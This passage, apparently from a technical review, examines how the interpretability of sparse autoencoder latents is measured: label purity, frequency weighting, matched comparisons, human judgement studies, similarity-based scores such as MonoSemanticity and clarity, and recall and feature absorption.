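The widest SAE has the best single latent but the lowest mean score. It also has the most latents above any score, because the number of good latents grew with width even as their share fell. The widest SAE therefore suits someone looking for a few clean latents, while the one with 3,072 latents is better for someone who cares about the typical latent.

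The best score is the weakest evidence of the three. It tends to rise by chance alone as the number of latents grows, and a latent that fired on just two nearly identical photos would score close to 1.

Quartiles take up little space and give readers much more information than a mean. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) scores written descriptions of 32,768 latents by how well each description predicts when its latent fires. The mean score is 0.72, with a quarter of the scores below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

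### Weighting by how often a dimension fires

Consider two invented SAEs, each with 1,000 latents, tested on the same 10,000 photos.

| | Latents | Photos that activate each latent | Purity of each latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, rare latents | 900 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Model A, frequent latents | 100 | 2,100 | 0.2 |
| Model B, all latents | 1,000 | 300 | 0.6 |

Both models have 30 active latents per photo on average. With equal weights, model A has a mean purity of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, compared with 0.60 for model B. But A's frequent latents account for 210,000 of its 300,000 activations. Weighted by frequency, A's mean purity is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, which is lower than B's.

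The equal-weight average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the dictionary, while the frequency-weighted average is the expected score of a latent that is active on a typical photo. In model A, about 21 of the 30 latents active on a typical photo are impure.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025) that the equal-weight average can mislead. Their extreme case is an SAE with M latents for N-dimensional activations, where M is much larger than N. N of the latents carry all the information needed to reconstruct the activations but are uninterpretable. The other M − N each fire on one specific pair of adjacent words. The average is excellent because nearly all the latents are easy to interpret, yet the SAE explains almost nothing about the model.

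They also compared several types of SAE, each with about 131,000 latents, on the language model Gemma 2 9B. Their score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a written explanation. The average score showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally. When latents were weighted by how often they fired, the average fell for nearly every type as more latents were active at once. The exception was a type trained with an extra penalty on frequent latents, whose weighted average rose at the highest numbers of active latents. At every sparsity level, the latents that fired most often tended to be the least interpretable.

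Smith and colleagues worry that this penalty may simply split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Such a split would leave the frequency-weighted average unchanged if each part had the same score as the original latent and the parts' activations added up to the original total. The higher weighted average is therefore some evidence that the penalty did more than split latents.

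Frequency weighting has a drawback too, because it gives little weight to rare latents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies SAEs on GPT-2 and measures sensitivity, roughly how reliably a latent fires when it should. Increasing the number of latents from 3,072 to 12,288, with more of them active at once, lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.650 to 0.585. The sensitivity of common features fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956, and a frequency-weighted average would mostly reflect those features. Smith and colleagues recommend plotting both averages, which seems right.

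### Why a wider dictionary can look purer

A wider SAE can split one latent into several narrower ones, and sometimes this is a real improvement. In the ten-label animal dataset, a latent that responds equally to dogs and cats has a purity of 0.70. Splitting it into a dog latent and a cat latent gives two latents with a purity of 1.

Average purity can rise without any latent becoming purer, if a wider SAE splits latents that were already pure. Suppose an SAE has ten latents that fire equally often, five with a purity of 1 and five with a purity of 0.5, for an average of 0.75. A wider SAE keeps the five impure latents and splits each pure one into four, so that a "dog" latent becomes four latents for different kinds of dog. Now 20 of the 25 latents are pure, and the average is 0.90. The frequency-weighted average stays at 0.75 if each input that activated one of the original pure latents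 now activates only one of its four replacements.

Frequency weighting doesn't help if the SAE splits impure latents into tiny pieces. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* describes the same weakness in document clusters. The standard purity formula weights each cluster's majority share by the cluster's size, but the score still reaches 1 if every document has its own cluster. An SAE with one latent per photo would likewise be perfectly pure under either weighting. Stanford NLP suggests normalised mutual information, which divides the information that clusters and labels share by the average of their entropies, so having many clusters lowers the score. That formula assumes that each item belongs to one cluster, but dozens of latents may fire on the same photo.

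*Med-SegLens* (2026) tried dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activations of a medical image model. The narrowest had broad, less interpretable latents, while the widest had split features and many more dead latents, so the paper chose 16. Splitting can also reduce recall, which purity does not measure. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found lower average sensitivity in wider SAEs.

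### SPARC and USAE

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used an average over latents to compare their method, SPARC, with USAE, an earlier method from *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Both methods train one dictionary for several models, so that each latent should mean the same thing in every model. At each training step, USAE picks one model's encoder at random and uses its latents to reconstruct the features of all the models. SPARC adds up the outputs of all the encoders and makes every model use the same 64 latents for a given image. It also trains the latents from each model to reconstruct the features of the others.

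The comparison used Open Images labels and three sets of features: CLIP's image features, CLIP's caption features, and image features from the vision model DINO. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues averaged the majority share, which they call label purity, over the active latents.

| Top images | CLIP image: SPARC | CLIP image: USAE | CLIP text: SPARC | CLIP text: USAE | DINO: SPARC | DINO: USAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
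| 10 | 0.795 | 0.601 | 0.726 | 0.548 | 0.796 | 0.643 |
| 25 | 0.742 | 0.553 | 0.683 | 0.494 | 0.740 | 0.586 |
| 50 | 0.695 | 0.524 | 0.650 | 0.468 | 0.689 | 0.543 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.495 | 0.612 | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.496 |
| All | 0.530 | 0.420 | 0.526 | 0.402 | 0.528 | 0.420 |

("All" presumably means all the images that activate a latent, since otherwise every latent would have the same score.)

SPARC scores better than USAE in every comparison, though the gap narrows as the top set grows. The standard errors are 0.0024 to 0.0026 for SPARC and 0.0028 to 0.0035 for USAE, so even the smallest gap, 0.107, is nearly 30 times its standard error. But these errors measure only the variation among latents. The SPARC experiments used a single random seed, so the errors don't cover how much the scores would change if the SAEs were retrained.

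SPARC and USAE did not have matching numbers of dead latents. SPARC had 15.6% dead latents for all three sets of features, while USAE had 31.0% for CLIP images, 39.1% for CLIP text and 9.3% for DINO. If dead latents count as zero, SPARC's lead in the top ten grows from 0.18 to 0.28 for CLIP text and shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09 for DINO. SPARC still leads in every comparison in the table.

SPARC and USAE also differed in how well they reconstructed the features. On DINO, R², the share of the variance in the features that the reconstruction explains, was 0.69 for SPARC and 0.11 for USAE. SPARC therefore did not gain purity by reconstructing the features less accurately. But an R² of 0.11 means that USAE had hardly learned to represent DINO's features. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues adapted the official USAE code to their own data, and a better-tuned version might score higher.

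They did not report label purity for SPARC without its two new components, so it isn't clear which of them helped. Another test gives reason to doubt that they did. It looked for the single latent that best predicted each of 432 labels. Full SPARC beat USAE but did worse than all three simplified versions of SPARC, on all three sets of features.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues warn that, because the labels are limited, a latent that scores well may still match its concept imperfectly, and one that scores badly may still be a good match for some concept. They treat the scores as a relative comparison under the same label noise. That is reasonable, but the noise could still affect the two methods differently if their latents respond to different kinds of concept.

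### Beyond the Hard Budget

Jacquier and colleagues ran a much better matched comparison. They started from a top-k SAE, which keeps the k largest activations for each image and sets the rest to zero, and tested two extra training penalties. One penalises activations outside the top k. The other penalises the sum of the activations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which pushes the SAE to concentrate activation in fewer latents.

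They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on features from CLIP, SigLIP2 (a similar image-and-text model) and a supervised image classifier, with k set to 32, 64 or 128 and three random seeds per setting. They used training data from ImageNet and Open Images but computed class purity only on ImageNet. Their binary purity is the average majority share over all the images that activate a latent, and their weighted purity also accounts for activation strength. The table gives the results for k = 32.

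| Model | Purity | No penalty | Outside-top-k penalty | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Binary | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.232 |
| CLIP | Weighted | 0.290 | 0.357 | 0.306 |
| SigLIP2 | Binary | 0.285 | 0.310 | 0.286 |
| SigLIP2 | Weighted | 0.358 | 0.382 | 0.358 |
| Classifier | Binary | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.310 |
| Classifier | Weighted | 0.417 | 0.553 | 0.479 |

Across all values of k, the outside-top-k penalty raised binary purity by 0.014 to 0.140 and weighted purity by 0.024 to 0.136. The ratio penalty helped less and made almost no difference for SigLIP2. The standard deviations across seeds were generally below 0.005, so most of the gains are too large to be due to chance.

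Neither penalty made reconstruction much worse. On ImageNet, R² with the outside-top-k penalty was never more than 0.001 below the baseline, and the ratio penalty raised it slightly in every setting. This is partly because Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to give the highest image-similarity score without making reconstruction worse. They chose without using the labels, so they did not tune the penalties directly to class purity.

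Dead latents were also too few to matter, at most about 3% of the dictionary on ImageNet. Keeping them this low depended on applying the penalties only to latents that the SAE selected at least once in the current batch of images. Without this restriction, one of the SAEs trained on Open Images had 2,514 dead latents, or 31%.

The comparison doesn't show how the gains are spread between rare and frequent latents. When k is 32, a latent that fires at the average rate can have a binary purity of at most 0.26. The classifier's SAE has an equal-weight average of 0.384 with the outside-top-k penalty, so latents that fire rarely must be raising the average. The penalty may have made frequent latents purer too, but the published averages are not enough to tell.

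### What to hold equal

A fair comparison needs to match more than the number of latents.

| Hold equal | Problem if it differs |
|---|---|
| Items | One model may face more examples of a concept, or more common labels |
| Labels | Broader or fewer labels change purity even if the top items are the same |
| Top-set size | Small sets look purer by chance |
| Active dimensions | Dead latents drop out of the average, and split latents count several times |
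| Sparsity | Latents that fire on more items usually have more mixed labels |
| Reconstruction quality | An SAE can look cleaner because it leaves out information that is hard to represent |

Sparsity and good reconstruction often conflict. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, stricter sparsity gave higher scores overall, but R² was 31.3% with one active latent per image and 74.9% with 50. Reconstruction also depends on width. With about 20 active latents, R² rose from 66.8% to 78.2% as the SAE in the first table grew from 768 to 49,152 latents. Two SAEs with the same sparsity can therefore still differ in reconstruction.

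One solution is to compare methods over a grid of settings. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses three widths and three sparsity levels, and reports R² along with the numbers of dead and duplicated latents. In one setting with 64 active latents, two methods had nearly the same R², 0.97 and 0.96, but one had 352 duplicated latents and the other had none. Duplicates would distort average purity, because the average would count the same latent more than once.

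Matching can also hide a real difference. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether latents from a protein structure prediction model are easier to interpret if they reappear when the SAE is retrained. A first comparison, matched on firing frequency, found no difference. But the matching had selected latents that fired often, and almost none of those were interpretable in either group. Reporting purity separately for rare, medium and frequent latents would expose such a problem and avoid the need to choose a single weighting.

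Even a well-matched comparison can't establish that the purer representation comes from the better model. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random language models tended to have lower token entropy than those trained on trained models, and often had similar reconstruction scores. Matching on reconstruction would therefore not have revealed which models had learned anything.

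## Checking the score against human judgement and label-free measures

Computing purity takes little effort because no one has to look at the items, but the score doesn't show whether people would agree that a high-purity set represents one concept. In the most direct test, Laina and colleagues (2020) binned clusters of images by their entropy purity and asked people to work out which images belonged in each cluster. Later studies have mostly compared people's judgements with scores that need no labels, or compared those scores with one another.

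### Sorting images into clusters

The clusters came from two networks trained on ImageNet photos without labels. SeLa assigns each photo to one of 3,000 clusters as it trains. MoCo produces only vectors, which Laina and colleagues divided into 3,000 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They computed each cluster's purity from ImageNet's 1,000 labels and chose ten clusters from each range of purity.

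Participants saw ten random photos from a cluster. They then chose which of two other photos fitted better with those ten. One of the two came from the same cluster, and the other was either a random photo from outside it or a photo from the most similar other cluster. Guessing would be right half the time. For each purity range, the second column of the table gives the number of equally common labels that would produce the same entropy.

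| Purity | Equivalent labels | SeLa, random | SeLa, similar | MoCo, random | MoCo, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 63–126 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 32–63 | 94.2% | 60.0% | 93.8% | 63.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 16–32 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8–16 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 64.7% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4–8 | 98.0% | 65.3% | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 2–4 | 99.8% | 63.8% | 99.5% | 64.3% |
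| 0.9–1.0 | 1–2 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

With random alternatives, participants did well even on clusters whose purity was far from high. They were right 94.2% of the time for SeLa clusters in the second row, each of which is as mixed as a cluster with at least 32 equally common labels. High purity was associated with groups that people could recognise, but they could also recognise some groups of moderate purity. One such cluster consisted of babies. ImageNet has no label for babies, so the most common label was "bassinet". Other clusters seemed to consist of felt objects or black circles. Both networks also tended to group dogs by fur, colour, surroundings or pose instead of breed, which mixes the labels even when every photo shows a dog.

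The test with random alternatives is fairly easy, though. About 12% of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. Someone who recognised a cluster only as "dogs", and guessed whenever the outside photo was also a dog, would still score about 94%. A high score therefore shows that a cluster has a recognisable theme, but not that people have identified it exactly.

In the lowest purity range, people's accuracy was 71.8% for SeLa and 89.8% for MoCo, so clusters of similar purity can differ a lot in how recognisable they are. If people always recognised some clusters and could only guess at the rest, they would have recognised about four of the ten SeLa clusters and eight of the ten MoCo clusters. Many low-purity clusters consisted of blurry or grainy photos. For the SeLa clusters in this range, people did better with a short written description (84.2%) than with ten example photos, perhaps because "low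 quality photo" is hard to guess from examples. The published 95% confidence interval for the 71.8% is 68.0% to 75.4%, but it is calculated as if the 600 answers about ten clusters were independent, so it understates the uncertainty about low-purity clusters in general.

When the outside photo came from the most similar cluster, accuracy for SeLa was only 55.3% in the lowest range and 72.2% in the highest. Even coherent clusters can produce low accuracy on this test, because the networks had three times as many clusters as labels and often split a concept, so the "wrong" photo could show the same thing as the right one. SeLa had separate clusters for portraits and full-body views of snow leopards, and for indoor and beach volleyball. A pure cluster can therefore cover only a small part of a concept, and this cannot be seen from its purity, which does not measure recall.

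Neither purity nor this test would detect that a cluster has two distinct meanings. If half the photos showed parrots and half showed rulers, the entropy would be 1 bit and the purity 0.90. The ten example photos would almost certainly include both, and participants would easily choose another parrot over a random photo. The agreement between purity and human judgement in the table therefore concerns whether a cluster has a recognisable theme, and is little evidence that it has only one.

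Clusters also have definite members, whereas a top set holds the extremes of a ranking. Participants saw random members of each cluster. The clusters average about 430 photos, and shuffled labels would give a cluster of that size a purity of about 0.16, so even the lowest range in the table is well above chance. But a random top 20 has a purity of 0.57 with ImageNet's labels, which would put it in the row where people were right about 97% of the time. The table therefore can't be used to interpret the raw purity of a small top set.

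### Ratings of dimensions from 162 vision models

Mahner and colleagues collected ratings of dimensions instead of clusters, but their evidence about purity is indirect. For each of 162 vision models, they measured the similarities between the model's representations of 22,248 photos of objects, and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. They were mainly interested in universality, the degree to which a dimension reappears in the other models.

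To get ratings, they grouped the 8,100 dimensions into 1,059 sets of similar dimensions and chose one to represent each set. Raters looked at the 64 highest-ranked images for each representative dimension and decided whether the images shared a concept ("semantic"), an appearance ("visual"), both or neither. Raters chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal.

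Category consistency, η², the share of a dimension's variance that category membership explains, also rose with universality. The correlation between the two was 0.63.

Universality had a correlation of 0.63 with η² and 0.55 with the share of raters who found a dimension interpretable. These figures don't show that η² matches the ratings, because they allow almost any correlation between the two, from about −0.3 to nearly 1. The evidence for label entropy is even less direct, since η² uses every image and label entropy uses only the top ones.

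The choice of images would also have made label entropy useless here. Raters saw at most one image per category, so that no category would dominate. The 64 images therefore always had 64 different labels and an entropy of 6 bits, the maximum for 64 images. With 1,854 categories, that gives every dimension a purity of 0.45, including those that raters called semantic. One dimension's images showed wraps, dumplings, salads and other dishes, and eight of nine raters called it semantic. They evidently had a concept like "food" in mind, which is much broader than the dataset's categories.

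A supplementary analysis by Mahner and colleagues comes closer to testing whether labels can replace raters. They predicted a dimension's average value for each category from the category's similarity to others in WordNet, then checked the predictions on held-out categories. Predictions were more accurate for dimensions that raters had called semantic or both, and this accuracy identified those dimensions with an AUROC of 0.82. It was no better than chance at identifying dimensions that raters had called visual or both. Object categories thus seem to capture semantic interpretability but miss visual interpretability. For example, one visual dimension collected round objects such as dials and wheels, whose shared shape people can see at a glance but which belong to many categories.

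No score could match these ratings perfectly, because the raters did not always agree. The median rater chose the majority answer 67% of the time. When a dimension's raters were randomly split in half, the two halves had the same majority answer in a median of 57% of splits. Raters agreed most on "neither" and least on "both".

Mahner and colleagues also tried replacing the human raters with language models. Three multimodal models described each set of 64 images, and two language models scored the descriptions for semantic and visual content. The resulting labels matched the majority of human raters for 52% of dimensions. The semantic scores correlated at 0.76 with the share of raters who saw a common concept, and the visual scores correlated at 0.54 with the share who saw a common appearance.

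### Word categories and word intrusion

Word intrusion is a much older way to use human judgement. A judge sees a dimension's top words mixed with one low-ranked word and tries to spot the low-ranked one. In the version Şenel and colleagues describe, there are five top words, and the intruder must rank highly on some other dimension, which makes it less likely to stand out just for being odd or rare. The test needs human judges for every dimension, so Şenel and colleagues proposed a substitute based on their 110 hand-made word categories.

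For a category with n words, the score takes the top λn words on a dimension and finds the percentage of the category's words that are among them:

score = 100 × (category words in the top λn) / n.

It does the same for the bottom λn words and keeps the higher result. The dimension's score is the highest result across all 110 categories. Şenel and colleagues varied λ from 1 to 10 and recommended 5. Varying λ measures recall at different cutoffs, with the size of the top set depending on the size of the category.

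At λ = 5, the average score was 12.0% for GloVe's dimensions and 5.1% for random ones. The random score is much higher than the 0.9% expected for a typical category picked in advance, because the method takes the highest score across 110 categories and both ends of each dimension. When Şenel and colleagues used only 30 categories, the scores fell to 8.4% and 4.3%. Scores from different sets of categories are therefore not comparable without a random baseline for each set.

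Recall can also overstate how pure the top set is. The top set is five times the size of the category, so a score of 12.0% means that only 2.4% of its words belong to the best category. Even with a perfect score, only 20% would. Label entropy would be high in both cases, because most of the top words would come from outside that category. However, recall penalises a dimension for covering only part of a category, which label entropy does not.

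Şenel and colleagues say that their score can replace word intrusion because people made the categories. But they did not run the intrusion test on the same dimensions, so there is no evidence of how often the two agree. They probably disagree at times, because word intrusion uses only the top five words, while the score uses about 455 for an average category at λ = 5. Judges can also spot groupings that nobody has turned into a category. Şenel and colleagues mention sun, lemon and honey, which share a colour, and snail, tractor and tortoise, which are all slow.

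### Similarity between activating items

Scores that need no labels usually replace the question "do these items share a label?" with "are these items similar?" The MonoSemanticity score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, answers it with a separate image encoder. The encoder turns each image into a vector, and the similarity sₙₘ of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The method then rescales a latent's activations to run from 0 to 1 and averages the similarities over all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both activations are high:

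MS = Σₙ≠ₘ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σₙ≠ₘ aₙ aₘ,

where aₙ is the rescaled activation for image n.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. This must be a mistake, because the paper calls its score a weighted average and reports values of up to 1.00, which only the version above can explain. For example, if a latent fires at full strength on 100 identical photos out of 10,000 and is zero on the rest, the weighted average is 1, but the printed formula gives 0.0001.

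MS is closely related to a label-based measure, the Rényi entropy at α = 2. If two images had a similarity of 1 when their labels matched and 0 otherwise, MS would be the probability that two images, drawn in proportion to their activations, share a label. This probability is nearly the same as Σₖ pₖ², the sum used to compute that entropy. For 40 dogs and 10 cats with equal activations, MS would be 0.67. MS is therefore roughly a label entropy that allows for degrees of similarity, as measured by an encoder.

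A user study tested the score with 1,000 questions and 71 participants. Each question showed the top 16 images for two neurons and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three answers agreed with the score on 79.0% of questions, averaged with equal weight across score gaps from 0 to 0.9. Agreement was 55.7% when the two neurons' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

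This is decent evidence that people can see large differences in MS. When the difference is small, their agreement with the score is close to chance. The 79.0% gives every size of gap equal weight, so agreement would be lower in a comparison where most gaps are small. Participants judged similarity, which is what the score measures, so their answers cannot show whether the score undervalues abstract concepts such as "tennis". They saw only the top 16 images, so the study did not test whether the score is right about weaker activations.

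MS is a poor way to compare sparse latents with ordinary neurons. At every layer of CLIP that the paper tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE latent scored at least 0.57. Part of this gap comes from the weighting. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve that runs four standard deviations either side of the mean, a typical image gets a weight of 0.5, and images more than two standard deviations above the mean make up less than 4% of the total weight. The score is mostly an average over the whole dataset, so it would be low even if the neuron's top images were all parrots. Label entropy avoids this problem when it is computed over a fixed number of top images.

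Clarity, a score that Dreyer and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mechanistic Understanding and Validation of Large AI Models with SemanticLens*, avoids it too. It is the plain average similarity between a component's top examples:

clarity = Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / (n(n − 1)),

where e₁ to eₙ are the examples' vectors. There is no need to compare every pair. If the vectors have length 1 and their average has length L, the result is (nL² − 1)/(n − 1). Clarity brings back the choice of a cut-off, and with it the chance that a mixed latent looks clean because its top 20 examples happen to be.

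Both scores depend heavily on the encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports the average cosine similarity between images in three models: 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. A latent that fires on random images would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP as the encoder and 0.07 with DINOv3. As expected, MS was highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3 for the same latents.

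As with label entropy, the remedy is to shuffle the activations among the images and rescale the score so that chance is 0. A raw score of 0.60 would become 0.17 with CLIP and 0.57 with DINOv3. Rescaling corrects for the average similarity but not for which images the encoder treats as similar, so if the encoder groups objects by background, the score will reflect that grouping.

The "semantic entropy" in *TopK Language Models* is also built on pairwise similarity, but it measures the spread of the similarities instead of their average:

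semantic entropy = −Σ_b q_b log₂ q_b,

where q_b is the share of token pairs whose similarity falls in bin b. Take 20 tokens, ten from each of two unrelated concepts. Of the 190 pairs, 90 are within a concept and 100 are across, so the entropy is almost exactly 1 bit. The measure can flag a dimension with two meanings, but it needs the average similarity next to it to tell one meaning from none.

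### Overlap between active latents

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that does without both labels and an external encoder. It describes each image by the set of SAE latents that are active on it, counting a latent as active if it exceeds its average activation in the training data. To score a latent, the method takes pairs of images that activate it and measures how much their sets overlap:

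overlap(i, j) = |Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ| / |Bᵢ ∪ Bⱼ|,

where Bᵢ is the set of latents active on image i. The score is the average over up to 1,000 random pairs. The reasoning is that images of one concept tend to have other things in common. A latent for birds' wings, for instance, should fire on images that also activate latents for beaks and feathers.

They compared this score with MS on 54 SAEs, which they trained on features from DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2 and tested on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 100 classes. For each SAE, they computed the rank correlation between the two scores across latents.

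| Features | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| CLIP | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Agreement was generally best for DINOv3, the model in which random images are least similar. Filus and Pokuciński take this as a sign that the overlap score is less affected by the encoder's geometry. The wide range for CLIP fits that explanation, but neither score is ground truth, so a low correlation cannot show which one is wrong. They also compared the overlap score with the variance of the activating images' features and found correlations from −0.45 to −0.94. This variance is closely tied to MS, although they describe it as independent evidence. For vectors of length 1, the average similarity of all pairs determines the variance exactly, so the second comparison adds little to the first.

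The overlap score also has a chance level, which depends on how sparse the SAE is. If ten latents are active on each image, two images that share only the latent being scored have an overlap of 1/19, or 0.053. With 64 active latents, the overlap is 1/127, or 0.008. These differences matter because the scores are small. One SAE with about 32 active latents per image averaged 0.084. Filus and Pokuciński report that top-k SAEs with ten active latents scored highest, but some of that advantage probably comes from the formula. If only one latent were active on each image, any two images that shared it would overlap completely, so every latent would score 1, whatever it responded to.

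Duplicated latents would also raise the score, because two copies of a latent count as two things in common. A latent for the colour blue might score poorly, since a blue car and a blue bird share little else, and object labels have the same weakness.

### Picking out activating examples

Other tests measure whether someone who has seen examples of what activates a unit can recognise more. Laina and colleagues' test and word intrusion are both of this kind. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated one such test for image models in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). In the human version, a participant sees images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then decides which of two new images activates it strongly.

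Their Machine Interpretability Score replaces the participant with a model of how similar people find two images. For a new image q, let Δ(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(α[Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)]),

where q₊ and q₋ are the strongly and weakly activating new images, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α sets how decisive the simulated participant is. The score is the average over many such questions. It agreed well with people's accuracy, and it was cheap enough to apply to more than 70 million units in 835 models.

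Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the intrusion test to language models in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. A person or a language model sees several passages that activate a latent and has to find the one added passage that does not. Many earlier tests asked a language model to describe the latent and then scored the description, so a low score could mean that the latent was incoherent or just that the description was bad. The intrusion test uses no description, so a bad one can't lower the score, though a judge can still fail because the pattern is hard to see.

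These tests need no labels, and an analyst can draw the activating examples from any part of a latent's range. However, their results depend on the choice of non-activating examples, much as entropy scores depend on the choice of labels. Changing only the outside photo lowered accuracy on Laina and colleagues' purest SeLa clusters from 98.8% to 72.2%. A published accuracy means little unless the paper explains where the non-activating examples came from.

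### When the measures disagree

An idealised case shows the differences most clearly. Suppose images of the same concept have a similarity of 1, unrelated images have a similarity of 0, and judges answer correctly whenever the images allow it and guess otherwise. The table gives the expected results for large top sets with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The two-choice test uses ten example images and a non-activating alternative, and the intrusion test uses four activating images and one intruder.

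| What activates the latent | Purity | Average similarity | Semantic entropy (bits) | Two-choice test | Intrusion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| All 118 dog breeds | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Parrots and rulers equally | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 75% |
| Unrelated images of every class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 20% |

The 75% comes from counting the possible draws. Four images drawn at random from the parrots and rulers are all of one kind an eighth of the time and two of each kind three-eighths of the time. In both cases the intruder is the only image of its kind. In the other half of draws, three images are of one kind and one is of the other, so the judge must guess between the odd activating image and the intruder.

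The latent for parrots and rulers ranks far above the one for dogs on purity, but below it on average similarity and the intrusion test. So when a latent has low purity but high similarity, the likely reason is that the labels are too narrow or do not include the concept. A useful check is whether other models form the same group. Laina and colleagues measured how well SeLa's and MoCo's clusters agreed with ImageNet's labels and with each other, on a scale corrected for chance where 100 is perfect agreement. SeLa scored 40.7 and MoCo 37.3 against the labels, but they scored 44.0 against each other, so some of the structure they share must be absent from the labels.

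High purity with low similarity is harder to interpret. The latent may have two meanings, since a second label lowers purity only slightly when there are 1,000 labels. The label may also be broad, or the concept may be abstract, with examples that look nothing alike. The semantic entropy or the two-choice test helps to tell these cases apart. Two distinct groups of images give a wide spread of similarities and good accuracy in the two-choice test, whereas images that share only a vague label should give lower accuracy. Looking at the images settles most cases faster than computing another score.

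When two label-free scores disagree, we often learn more about the scores than about the latent. Filus and Pokuciński show the top images for two DINOv3 latents, one with a mixture of islands and musical instruments and the other with animals, textures, boats and food. Their overlap score was 0.12 for the first and 0.05 for the second. MS was about 0.3 for both, but slightly higher for the second. The overlap score gives the more sensible order here, but they chose the example to illustrate its advantages. Recomputing MS with a second encoder would show whether its ranking depends on the choice of encoder.

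Agreement can be misleading when the measures share a source of error. To compare MS with the overlap score, Filus and Pokuciński used each model as its own encoder. If CLIP's embeddings of parrots and rulers were close together, an SAE trained on CLIP might well have a latent for both, and the same embeddings would then make the two count as similar. The user study used a better method because it computed MS for CLIP's latents from DINOv2, a model with different training. Even so, two image models may make some of the same mistakes, which is a reason to include a few human judgements in any comparison.

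Purity, clarity and word intrusion all start from the top-ranked items, so none of them can detect a second concept that appears only at weaker activations. Most label-free scores also don't measure recall. A latent that fires on only half the photos of a single breed can get a perfect score on every measure in the table. Only scores that start from a category, such as the one for word embeddings, account for the items a dimension misses, and they need labels to do so. All of these measures are based only on which items activate a dimension, so even complete agreement among them is not a causal test.

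Some disagreements between measures are noise. With 20 items, or with three judges per question, a gap between two measures may disappear in a second sample. To be comparable, the measures should use the same items and cut-offs, and each score should be corrected for its own chance level. Rank correlations over many latents are more reliable than any single case, and the latents whose corrected scores differ most are the best ones to inspect by hand.

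## What a high or low score does not establish

A purity of 1 does not establish that a dimension detects the concept, encodes nothing else, matters to the model or would appear again if someone repeated the training. Nor does low purity establish that a dimension is meaningless. All of these conclusions need evidence that label entropy cannot provide.

### High purity with low recall

Suppose a latent fires on 20 of the 1,000 dog photos in a dataset and on nothing else. Its purity is 1 and its precision is 100%, since every photo that activates it shows a dog, but its recall is only 2%. A second latent fires on 900 of the dog photos and 100 cat photos, so its precision and recall are both 90%. With ten labels, its purity is 0.86, lower than the first latent's, although it is a far better dog detector. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, correctly ranks the second latent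 higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.04 for the first.

Precision and recall on new photos are the minimum evidence for calling a latent a dog detector. If recall is low, it also helps to know which dogs the latent misses.

When a latent misses some photos of a category, other latents may cover them, because a large dictionary can split one feature among several latents. *Beyond SAEs* gives an example from CLIP, using a dictionary-learning method called ConSDL. With 3,072 latents, one responded to golden retrievers. With 12,288, six latents pointed in similar directions and responded to details such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Two ordinary types of SAE kept a nearly identical retriever latent at both sizes, so width was not the only cause. To check for splitting, an analyst can compute recall for the whole group, counting a photo as detected if any of the latents fires.

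A latent can have high purity and still have gaps caused by feature absorption, which the sparsity penalty encourages. A latent for the word "snake" already implies that the word starts with S, so a "starts with S" latent that also fires on it adds to the penalty without adding information. The penalty is lower if the second latent fires on every S word except "snake". Its top tokens would still all start with S, so its purity with first letters as labels would be 1, and nothing in the top set would reveal the exception.

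Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption on this spelling task in SAEBench, their benchmark for SAEs:

1. They train a linear classifier for each letter on the language model's own activations. Its direction, p, serves as the true direction for "starts with S".
2. They find the latent that best predicts the letter, and add further latents as long as each raises F1 by more than 0.03. These are the main latents. Allowing more than one keeps ordinary splitting from counting as absorption.
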